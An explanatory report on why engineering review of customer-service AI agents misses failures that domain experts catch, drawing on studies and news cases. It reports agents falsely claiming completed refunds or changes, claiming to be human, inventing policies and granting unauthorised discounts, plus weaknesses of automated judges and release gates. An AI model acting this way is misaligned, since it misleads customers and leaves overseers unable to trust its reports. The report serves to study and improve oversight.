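# Expert review of deployed customer-service AI agents: the failures that engineering review passes

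## What customer-service agents do and how companies review them

A customer-service agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and can look up records or take actions for them. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Customers reach it through a chat window, app or phone line, where they would once have reached a human employee, called an operator. Companies use these agents to handle referral bonuses, coffee orders, drivers' complaints and much else.

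A company with thousands of conversations a day cannot read them all, so the engineers who built the agent check it mostly by running tests, watching operating figures and having a second language model score the conversations. In some companies, people who know the service also read a sample, and they find answers that passed every technical check but are wrong for the case, badly worded or improper. People often conflate the claim that reading conversations reveals faults that measurements miss with the claim that people who know the trade find faults that other careful readers miss. A study can support the first claim without testing the second, because engineers can read conversations too.

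### How an agent produces a reply

A language model works from the text it receives, which begins with written instructions. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of instructions for an agent that reschedules service visits. The agent must check the caller's name before it reveals anything about an appointment, confirm the existing date, look for free slots and wait for the customer to agree before it changes the record. It must not promise an exact arrival time. If the customer wants to cancel instead, the agent offers to pass the conversation to an operator, which is called a handoff.

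The conversation so far comes after the instructions. The software resends it to the model with every new message, often cut to a maximum length.

A company's rules seldom fit into the agent's instructions. Most of them sit in a knowledge base, a store of policy pages, procedures and answers to common questions. The software has to search it for passages relevant to the customer's problem, a step engineers call retrieval. The agent gets facts about the individual customer through tool calls, which are requests it sends to other systems, for example to read an order or cancel a contract.

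*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at the company T-Tech that answers questions about a programme that pays customers for inviting friends. The model receives the service instructions, the programme rules and an index of the 12 files in its knowledge base. Its seven tools are read-only, so it can look up a customer's applications and offers but cannot change them. After each tool result, the model either makes another call or chooses an outcome, mainly an answer, a clarifying question or a handoff. To answer, it drafts a reply, checks the draft against the retrieved evidence and the response rules, and then writes the final version. Ordinary code around the model rejects malformed tool calls and blocks a third identical call.

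Other companies leave the model less freedom. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a deployed agent that follows its steps in a fixed order. In the first call, the model identifies what the customer wants. The software then searches the company's frequently asked questions while matching its business rules against that customer's record. In a second call, the model weighs both kinds of evidence and chooses an answer, a clarifying question or a handoff. Code limits repeated requests for clarification.

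A company's policy can require a different action from the one the customer requests. *$\tau$-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank in which a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. The rules for that card, together with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead. The bank's knowledge base holds 698 documents, and the average task draws on about 19 of them and needs nine or ten tool calls. Even when given the necessary documents instead of having to find them, the best model of early 2026 completed fewer than 40% of the tasks on the first try.

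Every conversation between a customer and an agent leaves two records. The transcript contains the words they exchanged. The trace contains the transcript plus the agent's tool calls, retrieved documents and other internal steps. For example, when an agent writes "your card is cancelled", a reader needs the trace to see which card it cancelled and which policy page it had retrieved.

### What engineering review looks at

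Engineering review means the checks that the agent's builders make using tests, logs, operating figures, automated judges and their own reading. These checks measure different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how the agent will do on the others.

A software test shows whether the agent did a specified thing in a specified case. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit of 100 and sent a confirmation. It also checks the final status of the ticket and the refund, because an agent can report an action it hasn't completed, such as booking a flight when the database holds no reservation. Tests of whole conversations also need a customer, and *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026) explains how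 the ride-hailing company Lyft has a language model play one, with a goal, an account history and a temperament. If the case calls for a concession, the test compares the agent's tool calls with the concession it should have granted.

Error logs and traces show whether and where a component broke. Wu and colleagues used traces this way on 309 customer queries. The search returned the right entry among its first 50 results for nearly 97% of the queries, but the ranking component put it first for only 56%. Changing the language model at the end of the chain changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point. The engineers therefore knew to work on the ranking.

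Companies also review operating figures, which cover all the agent's traffic. Managers probably watch the automation rate most closely, which is the share of conversations that close without a human operator. In a randomised comparison at T-Tech, the new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, against 63.3% for the older scripted bot. Stoianov and colleagues point out that a closed conversation does not necessarily mean a solved problem, and they separately track how many customers come back. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which is some evidence that the agent was not simply turning customers away.

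Satisfaction scores, whether surveyed or estimated by a model, measure how the customer felt about the conversation. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of when to trust automated evaluation, includes a simulated shopper who wants all pending T-shirt orders changed to the same colour, size and cut. The agent reports that it has made the changes, the shopper leaves satisfied, and the conversation passes all three satisfaction measures, although the agent left one order unchanged. A shopper in that position has no reason to complain until the parcel arrives.

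An automated judge is a language model that engineers instruct to score or pass another model's conversations. It can assess questions that fixed rules cannot settle, such as whether a refusal was appropriate. Laskar and colleagues use both a rule-based checker and automated judges on the same conversations. The checker tests whether the agent called every required tool, recovered from any attempt to use a tool it did not have, and ended the conversation. The judges assess whether the agent completed the task, score qualities such as workflow adherence and communication from 1 to 5, and flag any action that the agent claimed to have taken but did not.

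The judges are instructed to grade the agent only on information it could see, and not to lower its marks for workflow or tool use because of a fact that never reached it. This is fair to the agent, but it means the judges mostly assess what the agent did with the information it had, and a customer may have been harmed by what was missing. This limit bears on everything an expert might add. For any check, automated or human, recall measures the share of real failures it catches, and therefore how much it misses.

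The release gate is the rule that automatically passes or fails a version of the agent. Companies differ in which checks they include in it. At Lyft, an agent may launch only if its graded test conversations meet explicit criteria. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands. An automated judge scored each test conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the gate did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or violated a hard-coded condition, so a conversation with the lowest possible quality scores still passed.

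Engineers also read records of the agent's conversations. Ung and Sharma recommend reading raw traces every week or two, and Anthropic does not take test scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. This reading can reveal many problems that metrics miss, such as an agent asking the same question twice or contradicting its own earlier message. An engineer's ability to tell that a fluent, consistent answer is wrong for a particular customer depends on what they know about the service.

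### Domain experts and expert review

A domain expert is someone who knows the service's rules, exceptions and customers. In expert review, domain experts such as senior operators, support-quality assessors or compliance officers read and judge conversations.

Long before AI systems answered calls, call centres recorded their operators' conversations, and supervisors or quality staff listened to a selection and assessed how the operator had handled the customer. Staff with that training can also review an AI agent's conversations. At T-Tech, professional support-quality assessors do this, looking above all for critical errors, which are errors the reviewing organisation has defined as serious enough to count against release. The company wanted a higher automation rate on condition that fewer than 5% of the reviewed conversation segments contained such an error. Some reviewers start without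 a list of errors and use open coding, in which they write free notes on what is wrong in each conversation before they fix any categories.

What such a person knows may not be in any file. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test environment for building support agents, has a language model play the head of customer support at an online shop. A developer has to write the agent's operating policy from company records (approved case transcripts, old emails, captured web pages and slide decks). The records contain nearly all the rules, but a few are known only to the support lead, who also knows which version is current when two documents disagree. An engineer who checked the agent's replies only against the records could not tell that one of them broke an unwritten rule. The shop is fictional, so the example shows how this problem arises but not how often it occurs in real companies.

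"Human evaluation" is a broader term than expert review, so figures for one do not apply to the other. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74% of the deployed agents in its survey rely on human evaluation, but it counts operators and end users as evaluators as well as domain experts.

### An invented conversation about a broadband account

In this invented example, set in Britain, a woman opens the chat on a broadband provider's website and writes, "My mum died last week. I need to close her broadband account." The agent replies, "I'm very sorry for your loss. I can help you with that. To open the account, I need the account holder's four-digit PIN." The woman says she will have to look for it. Ten minutes later she types in a number she found in her mother's address book.

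"Thank you, that's correct," the agent writes. "The contract has seven months left to run, so an early-termination fee of £84 applies. Before you decide, I can offer you 30% off the monthly price for the next 12 months if you choose to stay with us." The woman answers, "No. She's dead. Please just close it." "I understand, and I'm sorry for the trouble," the agent replies. "I have cancelled the line and the service will end today. The final bill, including the £84, will go to the email address on the account. Please take care."

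The trace shows four tool calls, all of which succeeded. The agent checked the PIN, read the contract, and searched the knowledge base, where it found the standard cancellation policy, which sets a fee of £12 for each remaining month. The agent then cancelled the line.

The conversation passes engineering review. The log has no errors, the fee matches the retrieved policy, the wording is polite, and the customer got the cancellation she asked for. The case also counts toward the automation rate because no operator took part.

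The expert fails it because the agent treated a death as an ordinary cancellation and charged a fee that the family should not have to pay. Ofcom's *Notifying a phone or broadband provider of a customer's death* (2022), guidance from the British communications regulator, last updated in April 2026, also says that families should not have to pay such a fee. It notes that many larger providers have a specialist bereavement team. It advises families to have the account holder's name, address and telephone number ready, with the account number if possible and perhaps a death certificate, but does not mention a PIN.

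## Kinds of failure that look acceptable to a non-expert

The agent in the broadband conversation made several mistakes that could pass for good service, including its handling of the termination fee and its offer of a discount. Such mistakes fall into four groups: answers that are wrong for the case, omissions, improper statements and lapses in tone. They differ mainly in what a reader has to know to notice them, and one reply can contain more than one kind.

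Most public examples reached the news because a customer complained. They show what these failures look like and what they cost, but not how common they are. They are also poor evidence of how well companies review their agents, because mistakes that reviewers catch in time rarely make the news.

### Plausible answers that are wrong for the case

An agent can state a real rule accurately and apply it to someone it does not cover. For example, a British customer who returns a faulty kettle relies on a different law from one who has changed her mind. If the agent treats the faulty kettle as a change of mind, it may quote a real time limit, and the customer may give up money the shop owes her. A reader who knows only one of the two sets of rules has no reason to object. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, asks companies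 to check for this error by comparing the agent's decisions with the nature of each refund request and the time limits and amounts that apply to it.

The agent can also choose the right rule and miss an exception. The CMA's example is an agent that ignores the company's own extended returns period. Another example comes from the simulated bank described earlier, which had to cancel certain lost cards instead of freezing them. Someone who reads "please freeze my card" followed by "I have frozen your card" sees an agent doing what the customer asked.

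Some rules give different rights to two people in the same transaction, so the agent has to know which of them is asking. Assessors at T-Tech found their agent confusing the person who sends an invitation with the friend who accepts it. An agent can also confuse two figures. In 2026 the owner of a 2021 BMW X3 contacted a Toronto dealership about selling the car back. A chatbot named Quinn texted him an offer of $27,162.79 and booked an appointment to complete the sale. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that this was exactly what he still owed on the car, and that the dealership explained that Quinn had mistaken the loan payout for the purchase price.

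A price exact to the cent looks like the result of a calculation. A used-car buyer would know that a loan balance does not determine what a car is worth, and would be especially doubtful here because the car needed major repairs. An employee noticed the mistake only after the customer had received the offer, and telephoned to withdraw it. According to UCDA, an association of used-car dealers in Ontario, the dealership then offered $20,000. The dealership returned to the original figure only after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

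The best-documented case dates from 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the part of the answer reproduced in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer who needed to travel immediately or had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused because it did not accept applications made after travel. When Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer the following February, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

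Air Canada's reduced bereavement fare existed, and the chatbot was wrong only about how to claim it, which made its answer more believable. Some later accounts, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), wrongly describe the policy as invented. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

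An employee who handled bereavement fares would probably have seen the error at once. But the answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which contradicted it, so a careful reader with no knowledge of airline fares could have found the error by following the link. The case is therefore better evidence for reading conversations than for having experts read them.

In April 2025 Cursor, an AI programming tool, began logging users out when they switched devices. One user wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam". As eWeek quotes it, the email called a limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI system, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell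 then wrote on Reddit that the answer was incorrect and that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

An invented policy is harder to check than a misapplied one. A reader can look up a real rule and compare it with the answer, but if a search finds no rule, the rule may be invented or may just not be written down. Device limits are also common in software subscriptions, so Sam's explanation was believable. To reject it, a reader would have to know Cursor's policies well or ask someone who did.

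### Omissions

An answer can leave a customer worse off even if every sentence is true, by omitting a deadline, a condition or the next step. The CMA warns companies that an agent can mislead customers by omitting information. Reviewers easily miss omissions because nothing in the answer is wrong. To notice them, reviewers have to know beforehand what a complete answer would contain.

A non-expert can sometimes tell that an answer is incomplete by comparing it with the customer's question. Mint's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* describes asking Olive, the AI assistant of Australia's largest supermarket chain, for the price of a product. Olive checked whether the item was in stock and explained the pickup fees, but did not give a clear price. Such an omission is much harder to notice when the customer doesn't know she needs the missing information and so doesn't ask for it.

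An article on the legal site Mondaq gives an example from American banking in which a customer writes, "That transfer was not mine." An agent might reply courteously with an accurate explanation of how transfers work, and a check for invented facts would pass this reply. But if the customer's message never reaches the staff who handle disputes, the bank may have failed to meet a legal duty.

The agent's correct response depends on the type of account. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, requires a bank to follow a set procedure once it receives a valid notice of an error. The notice must identify the customer and the account and say why the customer believes there is an error, but it can be oral. The bank may ask for written confirmation within 10 business days, but the oral notice has already started the process.

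Regulation Z generally requires written notice of a billing error on a credit account, sent to an address the lender has designated for such notices. The lender must receive it within 60 days of sending the first statement that contains the error. A customer who reports a wrong credit-card charge in the lender's own chat may therefore not have protected her rights.

Two bank customers can type almost the same complaint and need different replies. A customer who reports an unknown transfer needs the agent to pass the case to the disputes team immediately. A customer who disputes a credit-card charge also needs the postal address and deadline for sending notice. The reply "I've made a note of this for you" gives neither customer what they need. An engineer can't tell from the transcript alone whether a chat message counts as valid notice, because that depends on the channel and the bank's own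 procedures as well as the wording.

Human operators leave things out too. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 per flight. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply for the fare after buying a ticket.

### Improper statements

Some statements are improper even when they are accurate or kindly meant, because the company is not allowed to make them, either at all or to that particular person. A reader has to know what the company can deliver, who may approve it and what the law restricts to recognise these statements.

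Promises are the most familiar example. The appointment-scheduling instructions described earlier forbid the agent to promise an exact arrival time. A reader who doesn't know how engineers' rounds work will think "The engineer will be with you at nine" is a better answer than "between eight and one". But if the engineer doesn't come that morning, a customer who took it off work will hold the company to the time it promised.

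Discounts are a costlier kind of promise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* (Hinojosa) describes a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to grant them. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer a discount and raise it to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. *Искусственная помощь* (Ведомости, 2026) adds that the bot first offered 25%. The story comes from a social media post, so its details are uncertain. Anyone would question an 80% discount, but 25% looks like ordinary salesmanship, and only someone who knows the shop's margins and discount rules could tell that the conversation had already gone wrong.

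An agent can also disclose another person's information while answering a reasonable question. Suppose a man still shares a phone account with his former wife. He passes the identity check and asks where the company sent the last handset, and the agent gives him her new address. An engineer would see a verified customer and a correct lookup, but a senior operator, who may have dealt with people who moved to get away from a former partner, would notice the problem. The answer discloses the woman's personal data and could put her in danger.

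A non-expert can mistake blame for an explanation. "Your parcel is late because the address you entered was incomplete" sounds informative, but if the trace shows only that a delivery failed, the agent has guessed at the cause and blamed the customer. Sam's email similarly led developers to believe that their use of a second device was the problem, when the company was looking for a bug in its software.

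Unlicensed advice can be even harder to notice, because it resembles attentive service. A bank's agent may describe what a fund invests in, but if it also tells a customer that the fund would suit someone her age, it may have given a personal recommendation, which many countries allow only authorised firms or advisers to make. A compliance officer would recognise this, but a non-expert may find the answer more helpful. In a related case, according to the US law firm Revision Legal, a 2025 Federal Trade Commission order required DoNotPay to stop presenting its AI service as a substitute for a licensed lawyer. The order concerned claims about a product, not individual answers to customers, so it is only indirect evidence of how a regulator would treat a bank's chatbot.

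Agents have also claimed to be human. In February 2026, according to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), a caller gave Woolworths' assistant Olive a date of birth, and it began talking about its mother, supposedly born the same year. Another user wrote that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person". Woolworths said a staff member had written the birthday responses several years earlier to make Olive more personal, which explains the talk about a mother but not the reported claim to be a real person. The company removed the responses after customers complained.

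Olive's birthday lines were scripted and worked as their author intended, so a test that compared its replies with the script would have passed them. Woolworths also had little warning from customer feedback that the lines disturbed some callers. In Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, the company says that feedback since 2018 had been very positive and that many customers had mentioned Olive's personality.

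An American Express customer posted screenshots of a chat in which "David" insisted that he was human and then wrote a haiku on request. Asianet Newsable reports that the customer had contacted the company about a double payment and got what he wanted, so the company would probably record the conversation as a success. The haiku is weak evidence that "David" was an AI, since a human operator could also write one. The CMA advises companies to tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing it might affect their decisions.

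### Lapses of tone

The failures that reviewers overlook are usually in polite replies. Other failures are obvious even to someone who knows nothing about the business. In January 2024, a customer trying to find a missing parcel asked the chatbot of DPD, a parcel company, to swear. It did, and it also wrote a poem criticising the company. The exchange spread on social media, and DPD soon switched the chatbot off.

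A customer writes that this is her third message about the same broken boiler, and the agent answers, "Thanks for getting in touch! I'd be happy to help." That would be a good answer to a first message, but an operator who has taken such calls knows it will make the customer think nobody read the other two. Agents also respond cheerfully to bad news when they fail to take account of what the customer has said. "Great, let's get your claim started!" is a friendly way to begin an insurance claim, but it is inappropriate when the customer has said that her house burned down.

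The discount in the broadband conversation shows how a company can build a lapse into its procedure. If the instructions require an offer before every cancellation, a judge that scores how well the agent followed its workflow will give the agent credit for offering a discount to a bereaved daughter. An experienced operator would know when to skip the step, even if the instructions don't allow it. The offer may gain the company nothing and lose it the rest of the family as customers.

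Refusals are difficult because an agent can be right to refuse and still do it badly. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, studied how chatbots respond when a conversation is both emotional and morally awkward. They had a language model extract a user profile from each of 298 dialogues in an existing collection. A simulated user based on each profile then talked to widely used chatbots in five stages, from mild confusion through blame and open challenge to weary finality. The chatbots generally stayed safe and polite, but their answers could be shallow or repetitive. Some moralised rigidly, and others were so sympathetic that they no longer set a clear limit. These breakdowns became more likely as the user grew more emotional.

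The study did not use customer-service conversations, and its simulated users were often defending bad behaviour, so its results may not apply to a customer arguing about a bill. Language models did most of the scoring, with a small check by people. Still, the finding about escalation is a reason for companies to read the later turns of heated conversations, where an agent that began well may have started repeating itself.

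More sympathy does not always help. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work by Seitz in which sympathetic replies made a chatbot seem warmer but less sincere, and even experienced reviewers can disagree about how much sympathy is too much. They may agree more easily that a refusal should give the customer a next step. "I'm unable to help with that. Is there anything else?" is polite but doesn't offer one. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that California will regulate part of this problem from 1 January 2027, when businesses there must try to connect a chatbot's customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back.

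### What a wrong answer can cost in law

A company may object that its agent had no authority to make a promise. This can matter in contract law, but the company may have a defence without that argument. The BMW owner in Toronto responded to Quinn's offer by asking for more money, and the dealership then withdrew the offer. In UCDA's opinion, no enforceable contract arose. The mistake still harmed the dealership because of the publicity.

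Even in contract law, a company may have to keep a promise made by someone who had no authority to make it. This can happen under apparent authority, when the company's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the person may make promises on its behalf. Hinojosa considers this argument for the shop with the 80% discount. The weak point is probably whether the customer's belief was reasonable, since the customer had spent an hour talking the chatbot into the offer.

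Moffatt's claim did not depend on a contract with the chatbot's terms in it. The tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation, for which a customer has to prove five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed a duty of care because of the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal also understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its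 own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for the two flights, which would have cost 979.48 with taxes and charges at the bereavement rate. The tribunal awarded the difference of 650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02. The sum is small, but a chatbot that gives one customer a wrong rule may give it to everyone who asks, and each person who relied on it might have a similar claim.

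The decision has limited force as a precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it didn't produce and offering no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. A better-prepared company might do better. Lawyers in other countries still expect courts to reason in much the same way, using existing law. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts this for England and Wales. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think it plausible for South Africa, which has no reported case yet.

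A company can face other consequences even when its agent has made no binding promise. Mondaq's list includes estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a company from going back on an assurance that someone has relied on, and rules against unfair or deceptive practices. An agent can also cause the company or the customer to miss a legal deadline, for example by reporting that it has opened a dispute when it has not. A general warning that the AI may make mistakes is only one fact in the company's favour. It is likely to count for less when the agent works inside a customer's account, greets her by name and gives her a specific payment date than when a public web page lists the opening hours.

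Regulators, as well as customers, can take action against a company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds a company responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the consumer law it explains is.

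Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so its review of conversations could become evidence. Legal 500 says it is unsettled how much oversight is reasonable and how often a company should test and audit its chatbot's answers. The CMA recommends that "someone with appropriate experience" regularly review exchanges with customers, but it does not define that experience or suggest how many conversations to read.

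### The knowledge needed to recognise each kind

| Kind of failure | How it looks on the page | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule, wrong customer | An accurate statement of policy | Which people and situations each rule covers |
| Missed exception | The agent does what the customer asked | The exceptions, and the facts in the record that trigger them |
| Confused roles or figures | A precise, specific answer | Who has which rights, what each figure means and what amount is normal |
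| Invented policy | A confident explanation | Which policies exist, including unwritten ones |
| Omission | A true and courteous answer | What a complete answer contains, with deadlines and the team that must act |
| Promise the company cannot keep | A helpful commitment or concession | What the service can deliver and who may approve it |
| Disclosure of another person's information | A correct answer to a verified customer | Privacy rules, and the situations in which an ordinary detail is dangerous |
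| Blame | An explanation of what went wrong | What the trace supports, and how such faults usually arise |
| Unlicensed advice | A recommendation that fits the customer | Where the law separates information from advice |
| Claim to be human | Friendly small talk | The rules on disclosing AI, and the decisions that disclosure might affect |
| Ignored frustration or misplaced cheerfulness | A warm, polite reply | What customers have usually been through by this point |
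| Sales offer to someone in distress | A standard step in the workflow | The signs of distress, and when operators skip the step |
| Badly delivered refusal | A correct and polite refusal | What else the service can offer, and who can help next |

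## Why tests, dashboards and automated judges pass bad conversations

Few conversations reach a reviewer who knows enough to recognise these failures. Software checks the rest, and it can pass a bad conversation at several points. A tool call may succeed although the agent misunderstood the case. The customer may leave satisfied, or the automated judge may score the conversation well. Even if the judge gives it a low score, the release gate may still pass it. These problems need different fixes. Improving the judge, for example, doesn't help if the release gate never uses its scores.

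### A tool call succeeds but the problem remains

A tool reports success when it carries out the request it received, even if the agent sent the wrong request. The log of the broadband conversation would look the same if the customer really had been moving house.

Laskar and colleagues show how far such checks can differ from a judgement of the whole conversation. They built 500 test scenarios from the steps human operators took in about 350,000 real transcripts, then tested 17 models on them with a simulated customer and simulated tools. For the best model, GPT-5.4, a rule-based checker of tool use passed 90.6% of conversations, while five automated judges passed 45.0% on average. For Ministral-8B, a small model, the figures were 86.8% and 10.8%. The checker also ranked Ministral-8B above another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, although every judge rated Qwen3.5-9B higher.

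The judges were bound to be stricter than the rule checks, because they could not pass a conversation that had failed those checks. Their pass rates for GPT-5.4's conversations ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%, and the study has no human verdicts to check the judges against. It therefore shows that rule checks are far from enough to determine whether a conversation succeeded, but it does not show how many conversations failed.

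Engineers can write tests for skipped steps as well as missing calls, provided they have thought of the step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated refund desk to compare what different checks catch. The desk's payment tool will refund an order even if the agent never checked that the customer was eligible, as a real payment system would. Mohammadi took correct runs and introduced one fault into each, producing 50 examples of each of six fault types. A checker with eight rules caught every example of four types, including the skipped eligibility check, and none of the other two. It missed invented promises at the end of the agent's reply, for example, because none of its rules covered the reply.

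### A closed conversation counts as a success

When an AI agent says it has issued a refund, the customer usually cannot check this during the chat, so she thanks it and leaves. The conversation closes without a human operator and counts towards the automation rate. If the refund never went through, the company finds out only if she contacts it again.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures how common it is on $\tau^2$-bench. In this public test, a language model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Code then compares the final records with those the task required, so the result does not depend on what the agent says it did. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight model families. Of these, 1,730 had failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent's last message claimed it had completed an action and admitted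 no difficulty.

Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, according to the paper's breakdown by setting, though figures elsewhere in the paper range from 44 to 52%. Since most runs succeeded, false successes made up about 6% of all runs. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, even though Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason before it answers. Its written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked, without checking that it had.

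The share was only 3% in the phone company's tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the result. This may make a false claim harder to sustain, but Advani does not treat that explanation as proven, because only one setting works this way and it produced just 15 false successes. If the explanation is right, a company could reduce false claims by having customers confirm the result before the agent closes the conversation.

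Advani sorted the failures by looking for set phrases in the last message, and a manual check of 200 agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. The method may still wrongly count some agents that did most of a task and accurately reported that part. A second set of runs, from AppWorld, does not depend on wording. AppWorld tests agents on errands in personal apps such as email and payments, and some agents record success or failure in a database when they stop. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. These are not customer-service tasks, so the figure supports only the claim that the behaviour occurs.

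Tracking interrupted conversations would not reveal many of these failures. *GAUGE*, which also used $\tau^2$-bench, found that 96.5% of 1,485 failed runs ended normally. Repeat contact, which T-Tech tracks, is a better signal, but a 48-hour window will miss a customer who waits two weeks for a refund before complaining.

### Customers give their rating too early

A customer knows how the agent treated her as soon as the chat ends, but she may not learn until much later whether it solved her problem. Jake Moffatt, for instance, discovered the chatbot's error only when Air Canada refused his claim.

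*GAUGE* tested how closely satisfaction follows success. Three paid lay readers from outside the project read 150 transcripts of conversations with simulated customers and scored each for satisfaction from 1 to 7, without knowing whether the agent had done what the customer needed. They gave 40 conversations a score of 5 or more. The agent had failed in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), about the same as the 57.3% failure rate across all 150, so the conversations that readers rated as satisfying were no more likely than average to have succeeded. The researchers had deliberately weakened some of the agents, so these rates are not a good guide to how often real agents fail.

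The readers also scored how respectful, clear and helpful the agent was and whether they would come back, and none of these scores predicted success either. For example, the researchers stopped one of the weakened agents after six steps, so it completed none of its tasks. Each message up to that point read like competent help, and the agent's average satisfaction score was 4.64, higher than the scores of seven of the eight versions that could finish their work.

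These readers stood in for customers, and nobody asked them to look for errors, so the result does not mean that lay readers cannot find failures. The researchers also did not follow real customers to see whether they changed their ratings after discovering a mistake, so the effect of timing is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

### The fault lies between replies

An automated judge can assess a conversation without waiting for a parcel or refund to arrive, so it could in principle catch what customers miss. Zhang and colleagues compared one with human reading of conversations at Lumivate, whose agent takes orders for food and drink brands. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. The conversations came from Lumivate's own test software, which simulated customers of a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin.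 The scenarios were of 34 kinds, such as a large group order or a strict diet, and each conversation contained five to nine customer messages.

An analyst read whole conversations together with their tool calls, and recorded a problem only if it appeared in several conversations. In the first batch, the analyst found nine recurring problems, and the automated checks had caught two of them. With a sample this small, the share of such problems that the checks catch could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 defects, and the release gate had flagged none of the conversations. The run numbers suggest that the first batch was part of the second, so the two results are probably not independent. If it was, the two problems were probably caught in the judge's log of low scores, since the gate flagged nothing in the larger batch.

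After some fixes, the company generated 160 new conversations. One reviewer went through each kind of scenario, and a second tried to refute the first's findings. They confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems, including old faults that had come back and that the gate had failed to detect. The paper calls this a "human-in-the-loop" review, so people may not have done all of it.

Many of the missed faults can't be seen in any single reply. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in her cart, says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation looks fine unless the reader connects the allergy with the dairy items already in the cart. In another, the customer asks what her flat white costs, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says to confirm her order. The agent has to keep track of the order it proposed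 three messages earlier, and a reader has to check that message to see whether the price has changed.

Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's ability to catch faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, as medium. They rate its ability to catch most faults that appear only when replies are compared as low, very low or almost none. These ratings are not measured rates. They explain the difference by saying that the judge scores the last reply and so cannot compare it with earlier ones. But they also describe the judge as scoring the transcript, and its comments suggest that it often had access to more than the last reply.

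### The scoring sheet and the release gate lose the warning

Lumivate's judge gave three scores and could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. Zhang and colleagues found such notes in 125 of the 220 conversations they examined. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart, where the analyst also kept finding faults. None of the three scores covered such faults, and the judge marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. An engineer who saw only the scores would conclude that the agent had a problem with its tone, and might rewrite its greetings without fixing how it handled orders.

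Lumivate's reviewers had confirmed 30 recurring problems by reading conversations across the batches, and half of these problems fit no category on the automated judge's sheet.

| What the problem concerned | Recurring problems | Matching category |
|---|---|---|
| Cart contents, quantities and which order the customer means | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
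| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Order confirmation and budget limits | 3 | None |
| Recovery, for example after the customer withdraws a request for an operator | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergies and items out of stock | 2 | None |

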